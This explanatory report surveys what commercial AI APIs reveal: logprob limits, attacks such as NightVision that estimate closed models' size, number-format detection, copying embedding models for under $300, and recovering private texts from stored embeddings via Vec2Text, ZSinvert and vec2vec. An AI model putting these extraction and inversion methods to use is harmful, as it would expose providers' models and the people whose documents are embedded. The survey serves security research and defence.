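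The service does not always behave as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, developers compared several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per position, the most the tester reported trying. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one, and requests for two or more caused a server error. A later test got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The developers thought this was a fault rather than a policy, but while it lasted, these models fitted Ellis's description of a single logprob.

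| Models | Logprobs per position | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide, undated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 with reasoning off, as the documentation implies | OpenAI's guide and API reference, both undated |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Between 1 and 20 with reasoning off | Developers' tests, the last no earlier than March 2026 |
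| GPT-5 | None | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | 5 | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | 20 | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | None | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |

The Gemini entry is the least certain, because Liu and colleagues don't say which versions they mean. They don't cover xAI's Grok models. The GPT-4 entry is probably out of date, since OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. The company's API reference still lists logit bias.

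### What 20 likely tokens can show

A list of 20 logprobs reveals very little about a model's width. Lists for the same 20 tokens can vary in at most 20 directions, no matter how many someone collects, so nobody can use them to measure a width of 4,096.

The likely tokens are also the ones the bottleneck affects least. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that a model of width two can identify the right top token and give it almost any probability. This works because the tokens can be spaced around a circle, with the hidden state as an arrow from the center. The token the arrow points to gets the highest score, and lengthening the arrow raises that token's probability toward 100%. Any token can therefore get the highest score, which was impossible in the toy model of width one.

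*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this from the top token to the top several. It proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens, and experiments on random and trained matrices support this. A narrow model's top probabilities can therefore look much like a wide one's. The differences appear among the thousands of unlikely tokens that a shortened list leaves out, so shortening the list hides the model's width fairly well.

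Nie and colleagues worked out exactly how much a shortened list leaves unknown about the model's other probabilities, which depends on whether the API returns true logprobs or only relative scores. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and the API returns the top two, with relative scores of 2 and 1. Each of the three hidden tokens could have any score up to 1, so their combined probability could range from almost zero, if they all score very low, to about 45%, if they all score 1. True logprobs might instead show that the top two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 26%. The hidden tokens would then share exactly 4%, and only the split among them would be unknown.

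The general formula for relative scores is

U = (V − K) · exp(τ) / [Z + (V − K) · exp(τ)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary, K is the number of visible tokens, τ is the lowest visible score and Z is the sum of exp(score) over the visible tokens. U is the largest possible gap, in the probability of any set of tokens, between two models that would both produce the same visible list. With true logprobs, the gap is normally just the total probability of the hidden tokens.

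Nie and colleagues calculated both quantities for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model they had trained further on school mathematics. With 20 visible tokens, U averaged 0.908 and the hidden tokens' actual share of the probability averaged 0.176. The paper gives more prominence to the larger number, but the smaller one is the relevant measure for OpenAI's API, because that API returns true logprobs. Someone who sees 20 logprobs knows the exact probabilities of those tokens and the combined probability of the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, they could not work out from that list alone how the other 151,916 tokens divide their share.

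This limit applies to one list at a time. Nie and colleagues leave open whether someone could do better by using patterns across many lists, such as the low logit rank that Golowich's group found. Knowing which open model a company started from would also help. With that knowledge and an assumption about how far training had moved the scores, U fell from 0.908 to as little as 0.492, but the assumption often failed after heavy fine-tuning.

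Hiding most of the probabilities also does little to protect a model's skills. Training on mathematics had raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 4.0% to 44.6%. Nie and colleagues then tried to pass this gain on to fresh copies of the original model:

| What the copy learned from | GSM8K score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The top 20 logprobs on math questions | 8.8% | 12% |
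| Every logit on the same kind of questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked answers, as plain text | 43.0% | 96% |

Training on plain text worked best, and text is an output every provider has to sell. The comparison probably overstates how well all three methods work, because the copies started from the same weights as the model they imitated. The ranking is less clear in programming, where the top logprobs recovered 46% of the gain and the full logits 44%. Text again did best, recovering essentially all of it.

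### How rounding gives away the number format

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that the logprobs from a single API call are enough to tell which number format a provider's model used for its logits.

Near 1, neighboring values are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, a 32-bit format, and about 0.008 apart in BF16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time. Logits in BF16 therefore lie on a coarse grid. The API converts them to logprobs in FP32 by subtracting the same constant from every logit, which shifts them all off the grid by the same amount.

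Suppose a number format allows only multiples of 0.25, and a vocabulary of three tokens has logits 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The logprobs are about −0.53, −1.28 and −2.03, none of which is a multiple of 0.25. Adding about 2.78 to each makes all three multiples of 0.25 again. If the logits had come from a much finer format, probably no single shift would have done this for all three.

A number in BF16 has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting one of the coarser 8-bit formats, known as FP8. If three numbers all fit, it could still be a coincidence, but if 20 do, it almost certainly isn't, because the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰. The researchers checked the method on a small open model after converting its logits to various formats. The main error was mistaking one version of FP8 for another, which happened 11% of the time.

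Zhang and colleagues then sent 100 prompts to each of several commercial models. They found FP32 logits in OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and BF16 logits in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32. For every model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts indicated the same format. Neither company has confirmed the results.

The BF16 findings are stronger than the FP32 ones. A shift that puts 20 numbers onto a coarse grid is positive evidence that the grid exists, but the method reports FP32 whenever it finds no grid, which may happen for other reasons. For example, if a provider rescales its logits in FP32 just before computing the probabilities, the traces of a coarser format disappear. Gemini 2.0 and the older GPT models may therefore have used BF16 internally. OpenAI's apparent switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also be a change in the last few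 steps of its software rather than in the model.

Even a correct answer identifies only the format of the logits. The rest of the model may use other formats, and the result doesn't show how the company trained it. The method would mainly help customers notice if a provider had quietly moved a model to a cheaper format. A provider can defeat it by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. The researchers thought publication carried little risk, partly because they believed that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer returned logprobs. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, but the documentation suggests that some smaller models in its family still do.

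### NightVision: one logprob at a time

NightVision, the method from Ellis and colleagues, needs less from the API than the 2024 attacks did. It assumes that the customer can see the logprob of each token the model chooses, adjust how random the choice is, and measure how long the reply takes. It uses this access to estimate the model's width, depth and total parameter count. It does not need logit bias or a list of other likely tokens.

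The width estimate still relies on counting directions, which requires logprobs for the same few thousand tokens after thousands of different prompts. Without logit bias, a customer sees a token's logprob only when the model outputs that token, so observing a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 requests on average. Ellis and colleagues prove that, if all tokens were equally likely, the number of requests needed to collect the data would grow roughly as the vocabulary size times the number of prompts times the logarithm of the number of prompts. For 100,000 tokens and 4,096 prompts, this is around 3.4 billion requests, ignoring constant factors.

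The resulting data are also harder to interpret. In the 2024 attacks, the singular values fell sharply at the true width, but here they decline gradually, so the researchers have to judge where the real directions end and the noise begins. They round their estimate to a multiple of 128, which makes an exactly correct answer more likely because developers nearly always choose such widths.

Depth comes from timing. While a model reads the prompt, the attention part of every layer compares each token with the others. For long prompts this work dominates, so the delay before the first token is approximately

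delay ≈ a + b · layers · width · (prompt length)²

Here a is a fixed overhead and b depends on the hardware, the software and details of the model's design. Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples the part of the delay above the overhead. Someone who knows b can calculate the number of layers times the width from how quickly the delay grows with prompt length. Dividing by the estimated width gives the number of layers. A formula based on the design of Meta's Llama models then converts width and depth into a parameter count.

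An error in the width estimate also affects the estimates of depth and parameter count. Suppose timing measurements correctly put layers times width at 131,072. With the true width of 4,096, the model has 32 layers, but a width estimate that is 20% too low gives 40. Under the simple rule that parameter count is proportional to layers times width squared, the parameter estimate is also 20% too low, because the errors in width and depth partly cancel.

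The 32 open models tested had 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The width estimates were off by 23% on average, which for a true width of 4,096 would mean an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. The average error was lower for mixture-of-experts models, at 9%. The largest errors, 49% to 64%, were for dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found that even with their largest budget they had not collected enough data to reveal all the directions, so the estimate was far too low.

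For models with more than three billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average. An error of that size could put a 7-billion-parameter model at 3.3 billion or 10.7 billion. Errors were much smaller for some models, including OLMo-3-7B, where they were 20% for depth and 18% for parameters. Below three billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because processing the prompt no longer accounted for most of the delay.

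The 53% figure also relies on already knowing the width accurately, which an outsider would not for a closed model. When the researchers used NightVision's own width estimates on a group of larger models, with about 800 billion tokens for each, the average errors were roughly 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. These errors are closer to what an outsider would get, though the models differ somewhat from those behind the headline figures.

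NightVision's median budget was about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens per model, or $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The typical range of 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Nearly all of the money goes to estimating the width, since the timing part uses only 10 million tokens, or $10. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed. Ellis and colleagues think a more efficient method may exist.

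The researchers tested no closed model. Their timing results come from servers they controlled, where they knew the hardware and shared it with no other customers. Even there, the Qwen 3.5 models had a different value of b from the rest, so an outsider would need some idea of a model's design before timing it. They have not tested the timing method in varied serving environments or on mixture-of-experts deployments.

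Ellis and colleagues conclude that current APIs are not restricted enough to hide a model's architecture. Their experiments support this for an API that returns one logprob per token, but the most capable models no longer return any. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, and neither did Claude in April 2026, so NightVision has no data for estimating their width. Timing alone would give at best the product of width and depth, and only to someone who already knew the speed of the provider's machines.

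## What text-embedding endpoints reveal

A provider can stop returning logprobs and still sell its chat model, but an embedding endpoint has to return its list of numbers, because that list is what the customer pays for. OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Mistral sell embeddings. Anthropic has no text-embedding model, according to *The Commercial Tax* (2026), so this source of information does not exist for Claude.

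Embeddings can reveal a lot about the text they encode and something about the embedding model. The evidence that they reveal anything about the provider's chat models is much weaker.

### From a text to a single vector

Researchers use the word "embedding" for several things. A language model's first layer is a table that gives every token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, or vector. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) calls this the embedding layer and says its entries stay fixed after training. The model's output matrix also has one row per token, so *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) treats it as a table of token embeddings too. An embedding endpoint returns a single vector for a whole text and does not return either table.

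*Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Google's endpoint produces this vector. The layers of a model turn each token of the text into a vector. The system then averages these vectors (mean pooling), and a final matrix, the projection, converts the average into a vector of the length Google offers.

Suppose a model of width two processes three tokens and produces the final vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 2). If the projection returns both numbers followed by their sum, the customer receives (2, 2, 4).

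Learning to predict the next token doesn't by itself make a model's vectors useful for search. Developers therefore train embedding models on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

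It equals 1 when the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Why the vector's length may differ from the model's width

In the toy example, a model of width two returned a vector of three numbers, so inferring the model's width from the vector's length would have given the wrong answer.

For an earlier generation of OpenAI embedding models, the length of an embedding was the same as the model's width. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI added a special token to the end of each text and used that token's vector from the last layer as the embedding, without averaging or projection. The four model sizes returned embeddings of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 12,288 numbers.

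Google's projection produces embeddings of 3,072 numbers whatever the width of the underlying model, so their length doesn't reveal that width. Google also trains the first 768 numbers and the first 1,536 to work as embeddings on their own, so customers can request shorter embeddings to save storage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also lets customers shorten embeddings this way.

Other public details can reveal more about an embedding model than the length of its vectors. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) suspected that Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 started from BERT, an openly published language model. Cohere had released a tokenizer that used BERT's software, its endpoint accepted at most 512 tokens, as BERT does, and its vectors had 1,024 numbers, the width of the larger BERT model. These clues were consistent, but Cohere had not confirmed them to the researchers.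 They thought OpenAI's model was probably not based on BERT, because it accepted 8,192 tokens. They suggested it might be a decoder-only model, in which each token draws only on the tokens before it. Later timing experiments on an OpenAI embedding endpoint pointed to that design.

### Copying a commercial embedding model

Tamber and colleagues then copied both models. They sent each endpoint about 8.7 million search queries and web passages from a public dataset and saved the vectors it returned. They trained BERT models to produce vectors pointing in the same directions. The larger BERT model produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it needed an extra matrix to expand them to 3,072 to imitate OpenAI's model.

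OpenAI's vectors cost about $88 and Cohere's about $68. Training the larger BERT copy took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost roughly $198, so the total for either model was under $300.

The researchers tested the copies on BEIR, a collection of search tests on subjects from finance to medicine. The scores below are nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a system ranks the most relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

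| Model that embeds the queries | Model that embeds the documents | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy | Original | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Original | Copy | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Copy | Copy | 47.1 | 46.7 |

Used alone, each copy kept about 89% of the original's average score, though results varied widely between tests. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 88.0 against the original's 88.9 at matching duplicate questions, but only 40.0 against 54.7 on financial questions. On tests from the same source as the training data, the copy of Cohere's model slightly beat the original.

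Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. With 100,000 training examples, a smaller BERT copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on the tests closest to the training data, while the equivalent copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect this is because Cohere's model and the copy both started from BERT. That is plausible, but OpenAI's vectors were also three times as long, which may have made them harder to match.

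These copies were less of a bargain than the $300 price suggests. Another group had already trained an embedding model from the smaller BERT that scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, where OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0. Someone who only wanted good search results could have used ordinary training instead. A copy is more useful to someone who needs vectors compatible with the original's. For example, a company could use the copy of Cohere's model to search an archive already embedded with Cohere's model, at almost full quality and without paying for each query. A spammer could use a copy to test passages designed to rank artificially high in the original system.

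The copies reveal little about the originals' internals because the researchers chose the copies' design. The researchers recommend that providers start from a model outsiders can't guess and avoid publishing details that would identify it. They also note that Cohere had published embeddings of the dataset they used, so a thief could have gotten much of the training data for free.

### Recovering a text from its vector

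A customer who embeds a text already has it, so the vector is a risk only if someone else obtains it. Many companies keep the vectors of their documents in a searchable database, often run by another firm, so that an AI assistant can look up relevant passages. Some store only the vectors, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption is wrong, at least for short texts. The paper's method, Vec2Text, uses a trained model to guess the text from its vector. It then embeds the guess, and a second trained model revises the guess based on the difference between its vector and the target vector. The embedding and revision steps then repeat. Vec2Text needs query access to the embedding model but not its weights.

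The system's first guess was almost never exactly right, but after repeated correction it recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from embeddings made by GTR, an open model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. Even the inexact reconstructions of the longer texts contained most of the right words.

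The researchers also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names from the GTR vectors. The remaining errors were often small, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the same method to newer commercial models. It used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a one-line question, and ignored capitalization when counting exact matches.

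| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR | Hospital notes, 32 tokens | 26% |
| Morris and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, 81 tokens on average | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR | General / health-related instructions | 11.1% / 14.8% |
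| Elaasar and Lopes | mistral-embed | General / health-related instructions | 18.5% / 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | General / health-related instructions | 24.5% / 47.4% |

The two sets of results for GTR show how much these rates depend on the test. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, ran far fewer rounds of correction than Morris's group, and followed only one guess at a time. When Morris's group also followed one guess at a time, their rate for GTR fell from 92% to about 41%. The newer figures therefore don't show that the danger has shrunk, and a more thorough search would probably recover more.

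The results also don't show that OpenAI's model is inherently the leakiest. It leaked the most in all five categories of text, but the researchers trained each attack only once and tried only one method. Models with longer vectors leaked more (the lengths were 1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers), so vector length might help explain the ranking, but three models are too few to tell. The high rate for health-related instructions may not apply to real medical records. The instructions were questions to a chatbot, and many had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to guess.

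A rough reconstruction of the embedded text may be enough for an intruder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that doesn't need a new model for each embedding model. A general language model generates candidate pieces of text, and the system keeps those whose vectors come closest to the target. ZSinvert recovered the original wording less exactly than Vec2Text. Given the vector of an email congratulating someone on a promotion to "MD", it produced garbled sentences that still mentioned the congratulations, the promotion and "MD".

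The researchers applied ZSinvert to emails from the energy company Enron and had GPT-4 judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 judged that more than 80% did for every embedding model tested, all of which were open. "Any information" is a low bar, since a reconstruction that got only the email's subject right would pass, but a company would still not want an intruder to know the subject of most of its emails.

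Adding random noise to stored vectors protects against some reconstruction methods but not others. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount cut the quality of reconstructions to 13% of its former level and made search results only about 2% worse. ZSinvert, however, remained effective against the same amount of noise. Later methods may too, so it makes more sense to protect stored vectors as carefully as the documents themselves than to rely on noise.

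### Vectors from an unknown model

Vec2Text and ZSinvert require the attacker to know which model produced the vectors and to have query access to it. Other methods relax one requirement or the other. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trains a stand-in for the model on leaked texts and their vectors, so it never queries the model itself. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked text-vector pairs, while earlier methods needed 100,000 to 5 million.

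Methods that need less access are less accurate. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviews these methods and cites a test in which the stand-in method scored 0.22 out of 1 for word overlap on texts embedded by an OpenAI model. The paper also introduces a way to identify the embedding model behind a search system without seeing any vectors. Two embedding models often retrieve different documents for the same query, so if the hidden system returns documents A, B and C while a candidate model returns A, B and D, that candidate is ruled out. The method assumes that the document collection is public and that the hidden model is among the candidates. The researchers tested it on open models.

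In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped both requirements. They imagined an intruder who has stolen a database of vectors but has no access to the model that produced them and no examples of the original texts. The intruder has another embedding model and wants to translate the stolen vectors into that model's space, where existing methods can extract information about the texts.

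Translation is possible because good embedding models place similar texts close together. Two models may represent "cat" with unrelated numbers, but both will place it closer to "dog" than to "tax return". The researchers' system, vec2vec, learns a translation that preserves these relations. It is trained to produce vectors that are hard to tell from the target model's real ones, to recover the original vector after translating there and back, and to keep similar texts similar.

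In one experiment, the researchers translated vectors from GTE, another open model, into GTR's space. After they trained the translator on a million vectors from each model, 91% of the translated vectors were closer to the correct GTR vector than to any of about 8,000 others. With only 50,000 GTE vectors the rate was still 81%, but with 10,000 it was 1%, so an intruder needs a large number of vectors.

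The text also has to resemble the training data. For hospital records, the same translation picked the correct vector only 12% of the time. Some other pairs of models scored 100% on these records, but both models in each pair had started from the same open model, and their vectors were already partly compatible.

The translated vectors also retained information about the texts. Zhang's method reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails, and GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original for the best pairs of models. One email about an expense report awaiting approval yielded a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement". The experiments did not include any commercial embedding model.

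Jha and colleagues argue that embedding models converge on a universal structure. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from OpenAI and Mistral and found a limit to this convergence. Distances in one model predicted distances in the other well for texts that lay close together, with correlations above 0.8 in one dataset, but the correlation fell to nearly zero for texts far apart.

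They also proved, under idealized assumptions about contrastive training, why nearby distances should agree. If f₁ and f₂ are two embedding models and x and y are similar texts, then

|f₁(x) − f₁(y)| ≈ κ · |f₂(x) − f₂(y)|

where κ is a constant that depends on how strongly each model's training spreads texts apart. The approximation gets worse as the texts get less similar. A successful translation must therefore bend the space, as vec2vec can, because rotating and resizing it would not be enough.

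Agreement about which documents are neighbors is still enough to match records. Chen and colleagues took two databases, one embedded by Mistral and the other by OpenAI, and started with 15 documents known to be in both. From these, they correctly matched over 90% of the other documents the databases shared. They proposed the method for merging databases, but it can also reveal that two organizations hold the same document, even if nobody can read it.

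### The link to the provider's chat models

Providers often build embedding models from language models they already have. OpenAI built its 2022 family from GPT-3 models with between 300 million and 175 billion parameters. Google built its first Gemini embedding model from Gemini, and did the same for the successor described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026). An embedding endpoint might therefore reveal something about the provider's chat model to outsiders.

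Further training changes a model's weights but normally not its width or number of layers, so an embedding model should have the same shape as the model it started from. OpenAI's early embedding models fit this. The two smallest returned vectors of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, the same widths that Carlini's group later measured in the language models ada and babbage.

In a newer pair of models, the embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 returns 1,536 numbers, which is also the width of the language model babbage-002. The two may have a common origin, but such a match proves little by itself. Developers use 1,536 for many purposes because it is a convenient size, and a provider that adds a projection can choose any output length.

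Google's design hides the underlying model much better. Google changed the attention mechanism so that each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. The model averages all the token vectors into one, which discards most of the detail about individual tokens. The result then passes through a projection that was initialized randomly and has no counterpart in Gemini. Google trained the model in two stages and averaged the weights from several training runs. Its description of the architecture names the starting model only as "Gemini", without a version or size, so even a correct measurement of the embedding model's width would not show which chat model shared it.

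Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's knowledge stays recognizable after contrastive training. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) describes the training as moving texts into a new space and discarding the meaning the vectors had in the language model's output. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* offers evidence that some of that meaning survives. It passed text embeddings from open models through the original language model's output matrix and found that the highest-scoring tokens tended to be key words from the text. The two accounts are compatible if the vector still encodes the important words but no longer encodes what the model would have said next. The experiment needed the original output matrix, which an outsider doesn't have for a closed model.

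The age of OpenAI's embedding models weakens the link further. OpenAI was already selling text-embedding-3-large in June 2024, and *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026) still included it and the older ada-002 in its comparison of the company's embedding models. Both are too old to have been built from GPT-6 Astra. Google's embedding models are more recent, so they may be more closely related to its current chat models.

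None of these studies used an embedding endpoint to learn the width, depth or weights of a closed chat model. To do so, an outsider would first have to work out the embedding model's internals from its vectors, but the copies of embedding models made so far reproduce only their behavior.

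## What tokenizers and token counters reveal about training data

Logprobs and embeddings mostly reveal how a model is built, but a tokenizer can reveal facts about data, because developers create its vocabulary by running a program over a large sample of text. The program makes tokens out of strings that occur often. Several companies publish the resulting tokenizer but keep the sample private.

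### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method that began in data compression in 1994. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the sample into words and the words into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte. The 256 possible bytes are the starting vocabulary.
2. It counts how often each pair of tokens stands side by side within a word.
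3. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere in the sample, adds that token to the vocabulary and records the merge at the end of a list.
4. It counts again and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

Suppose the sample consists of the word "at" six times and the word "if" four times. The program merges "at" first and "if" second. If the counts were reversed, it would merge "if" first.

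The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a published tokenizer normally includes the ordered list. The list shows which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. Programmers often end lines with a semicolon and other writers rarely do, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

### From merge order to the mix of data

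In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of each kind of text a tokenizer's training data contained. They needed only the tokenizer's merge list and their own examples of each kind of text.

Take a sample that mixes prose and code, and suppose that only three pairs matter:

| Pair | Occurrences per 1,000 words of prose | Occurrences per 1,000 words of code |
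|---|---|---|
| at | 6 | 1 |
| if | 2 | 9 |
| my | 4 | 1 |

Let x be the share of code, and suppose the merge list reads "at", "if", "my". Since "at" came before "if", it must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

6(1 − x) + 1x ≥ 2(1 − x) + 9x, so x ≤ 1/3

Since "if" came before "my",

2(1 − x) + 9x ≥ 4(1 − x) + 1x, so x ≥ 1/5

Code therefore made up between 20% and 33% of the sample. A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair had to be more frequent than every other pair available at that step, so the range becomes very narrow.

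With n kinds of text in unknown shares α₁ to αₙ, each comparison has the form

α₁ · c₁(m) + … + αₙ · cₙ(m) ≥ α₁ · c₁(p) + … + αₙ · cₙ(p)

where m is the pair that the program merged, p is any other pair, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in the i-th kind of text after all the earlier merges. Finding the shares that satisfy a set of such inequalities is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The researchers' examples never match the original sample exactly, so some inequalities contradict others. Their program therefore allows small violations and looks for the mix that needs the fewest and smallest.

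Hayase and colleagues tested the method on hundreds of tokenizers that they trained on mixtures they had chosen. When each mixture had five categories, the estimate of a category's share was typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for natural languages, 0.06 for programming languages and 1.3 for types of English text such as books and web pages. Random guessing was off by about 20 points. Types of English text are the hardest to separate because they share most of their vocabulary.

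These tests were easier than the real task because the examples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training data. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but took their examples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. The estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish a tokenizer trained mostly on English from one trained on many languages.

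### Estimates for GPT, Llama and Claude

The researchers then applied the method to published commercial tokenizers, with these results (in percent):

| Tokenizer | Code | English web pages | Books | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 83.6 | 15.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 62.6 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 20.7 | 7.4 | 39.0 |
| Llama | 19.2 | 11.3 | 23.1 | 31.7 |
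| Llama 3, added tokens only | 30.2 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 48.5 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 3.7 |

The estimates mostly agreed with what the companies had disclosed about languages. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English. Meta had named 20 languages in Llama's Wikipedia data, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, and the method found essentially no Arabic or Hindi in Llama's tokenizer. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4o as better at other languages, and the estimated non-English share rose from 3.2% to 39%. OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed the exact shares for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude.

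The figures for books are less reliable because the method is weakest at telling books from web pages. It estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of every tokenizer's training data, including GPT-2's, although OpenAI had built that model's dataset from web pages linked on Reddit. Some of those books may be real, since OpenAI's analysis found some among the pages and developers may like books for their standard vocabulary. But a consistent error in separating books from web pages could produce the same pattern.

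### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

All these percentages describe the text used to build the tokenizer. The model is trained later, usually on far more text, which may have a different mix.

Llama is the clearest case. Meta reported that about 82% of the model's training data came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books. For the tokenizer's training data, the estimates were 11.3% from those web collections and 23.1% from books. Error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different sample with a larger share of books.

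Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's merge list begins with the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, followed by 27,744 of Meta's own, so most of its vocabulary reflects OpenAI's data. GPT-4 has the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, but that doesn't mean OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 63% code.

Even so, a developer wants a tokenizer that suits the model, so the tokenizer's training data and the model's are often related. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI has described its tokenizers as trained on its models' own training data, including text from Reddit. The mix of text in a tokenizer's training data is probably best read as a sign of what the developer intended. A tokenizer trained on 39% non-English text suggests plans for a multilingual model, whatever the final proportions in the model's data were.

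### Whether one dataset was included

The rare strings that became tokens are useful evidence of whether the sample included a particular dataset, such as the posts of one forum. The merge order provides little evidence of this.

Suppose a string must appear 100 times in a tokenizer's training sample to enter the vocabulary. The word "the" gets in regardless of what else the sample contains. A username that appears 90 times in one forum and 20 times everywhere else gets in only if the sample includes that forum. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, showed under a simplified model of BPE that tokens like this username, which are frequent in a dataset and rare elsewhere, are the strongest evidence that the dataset was in the sample. Once the tokens are known, their order adds almost no further evidence.

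Their test measures how much of a dataset's text falls on rare tokens and compares the result with the same measurement on tokenizers that the researchers trained without the dataset. It was generally more accurate than the best earlier method and needed at most 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96. Results were mixed when the researchers allowed only 1% false accusations, the standard that would matter in a copyright or privacy dispute. The test also assumes that an outsider can imitate the developer's training procedure and draw on similar data, which is much harder with a commercial tokenizer than in a benchmark.

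The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, contains the token " davidjl". Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, traced it to a probable source, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. The name is unlikely to have appeared often enough in an ordinary sample of text to become a token. GPT-4 could not reproduce the name and returned strings such as "jndl" instead.

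### Tokens that barely appeared in training

Failures like GPT-4's happen when a string is common in the tokenizer's training data but nearly absent from the model's. The model's embedding layer starts with an arbitrary list of numbers for each token, and training makes that list meaningful only if the token occurs often enough. Otherwise the token is under-trained, and a prompt that contains it gives the model something close to noise.

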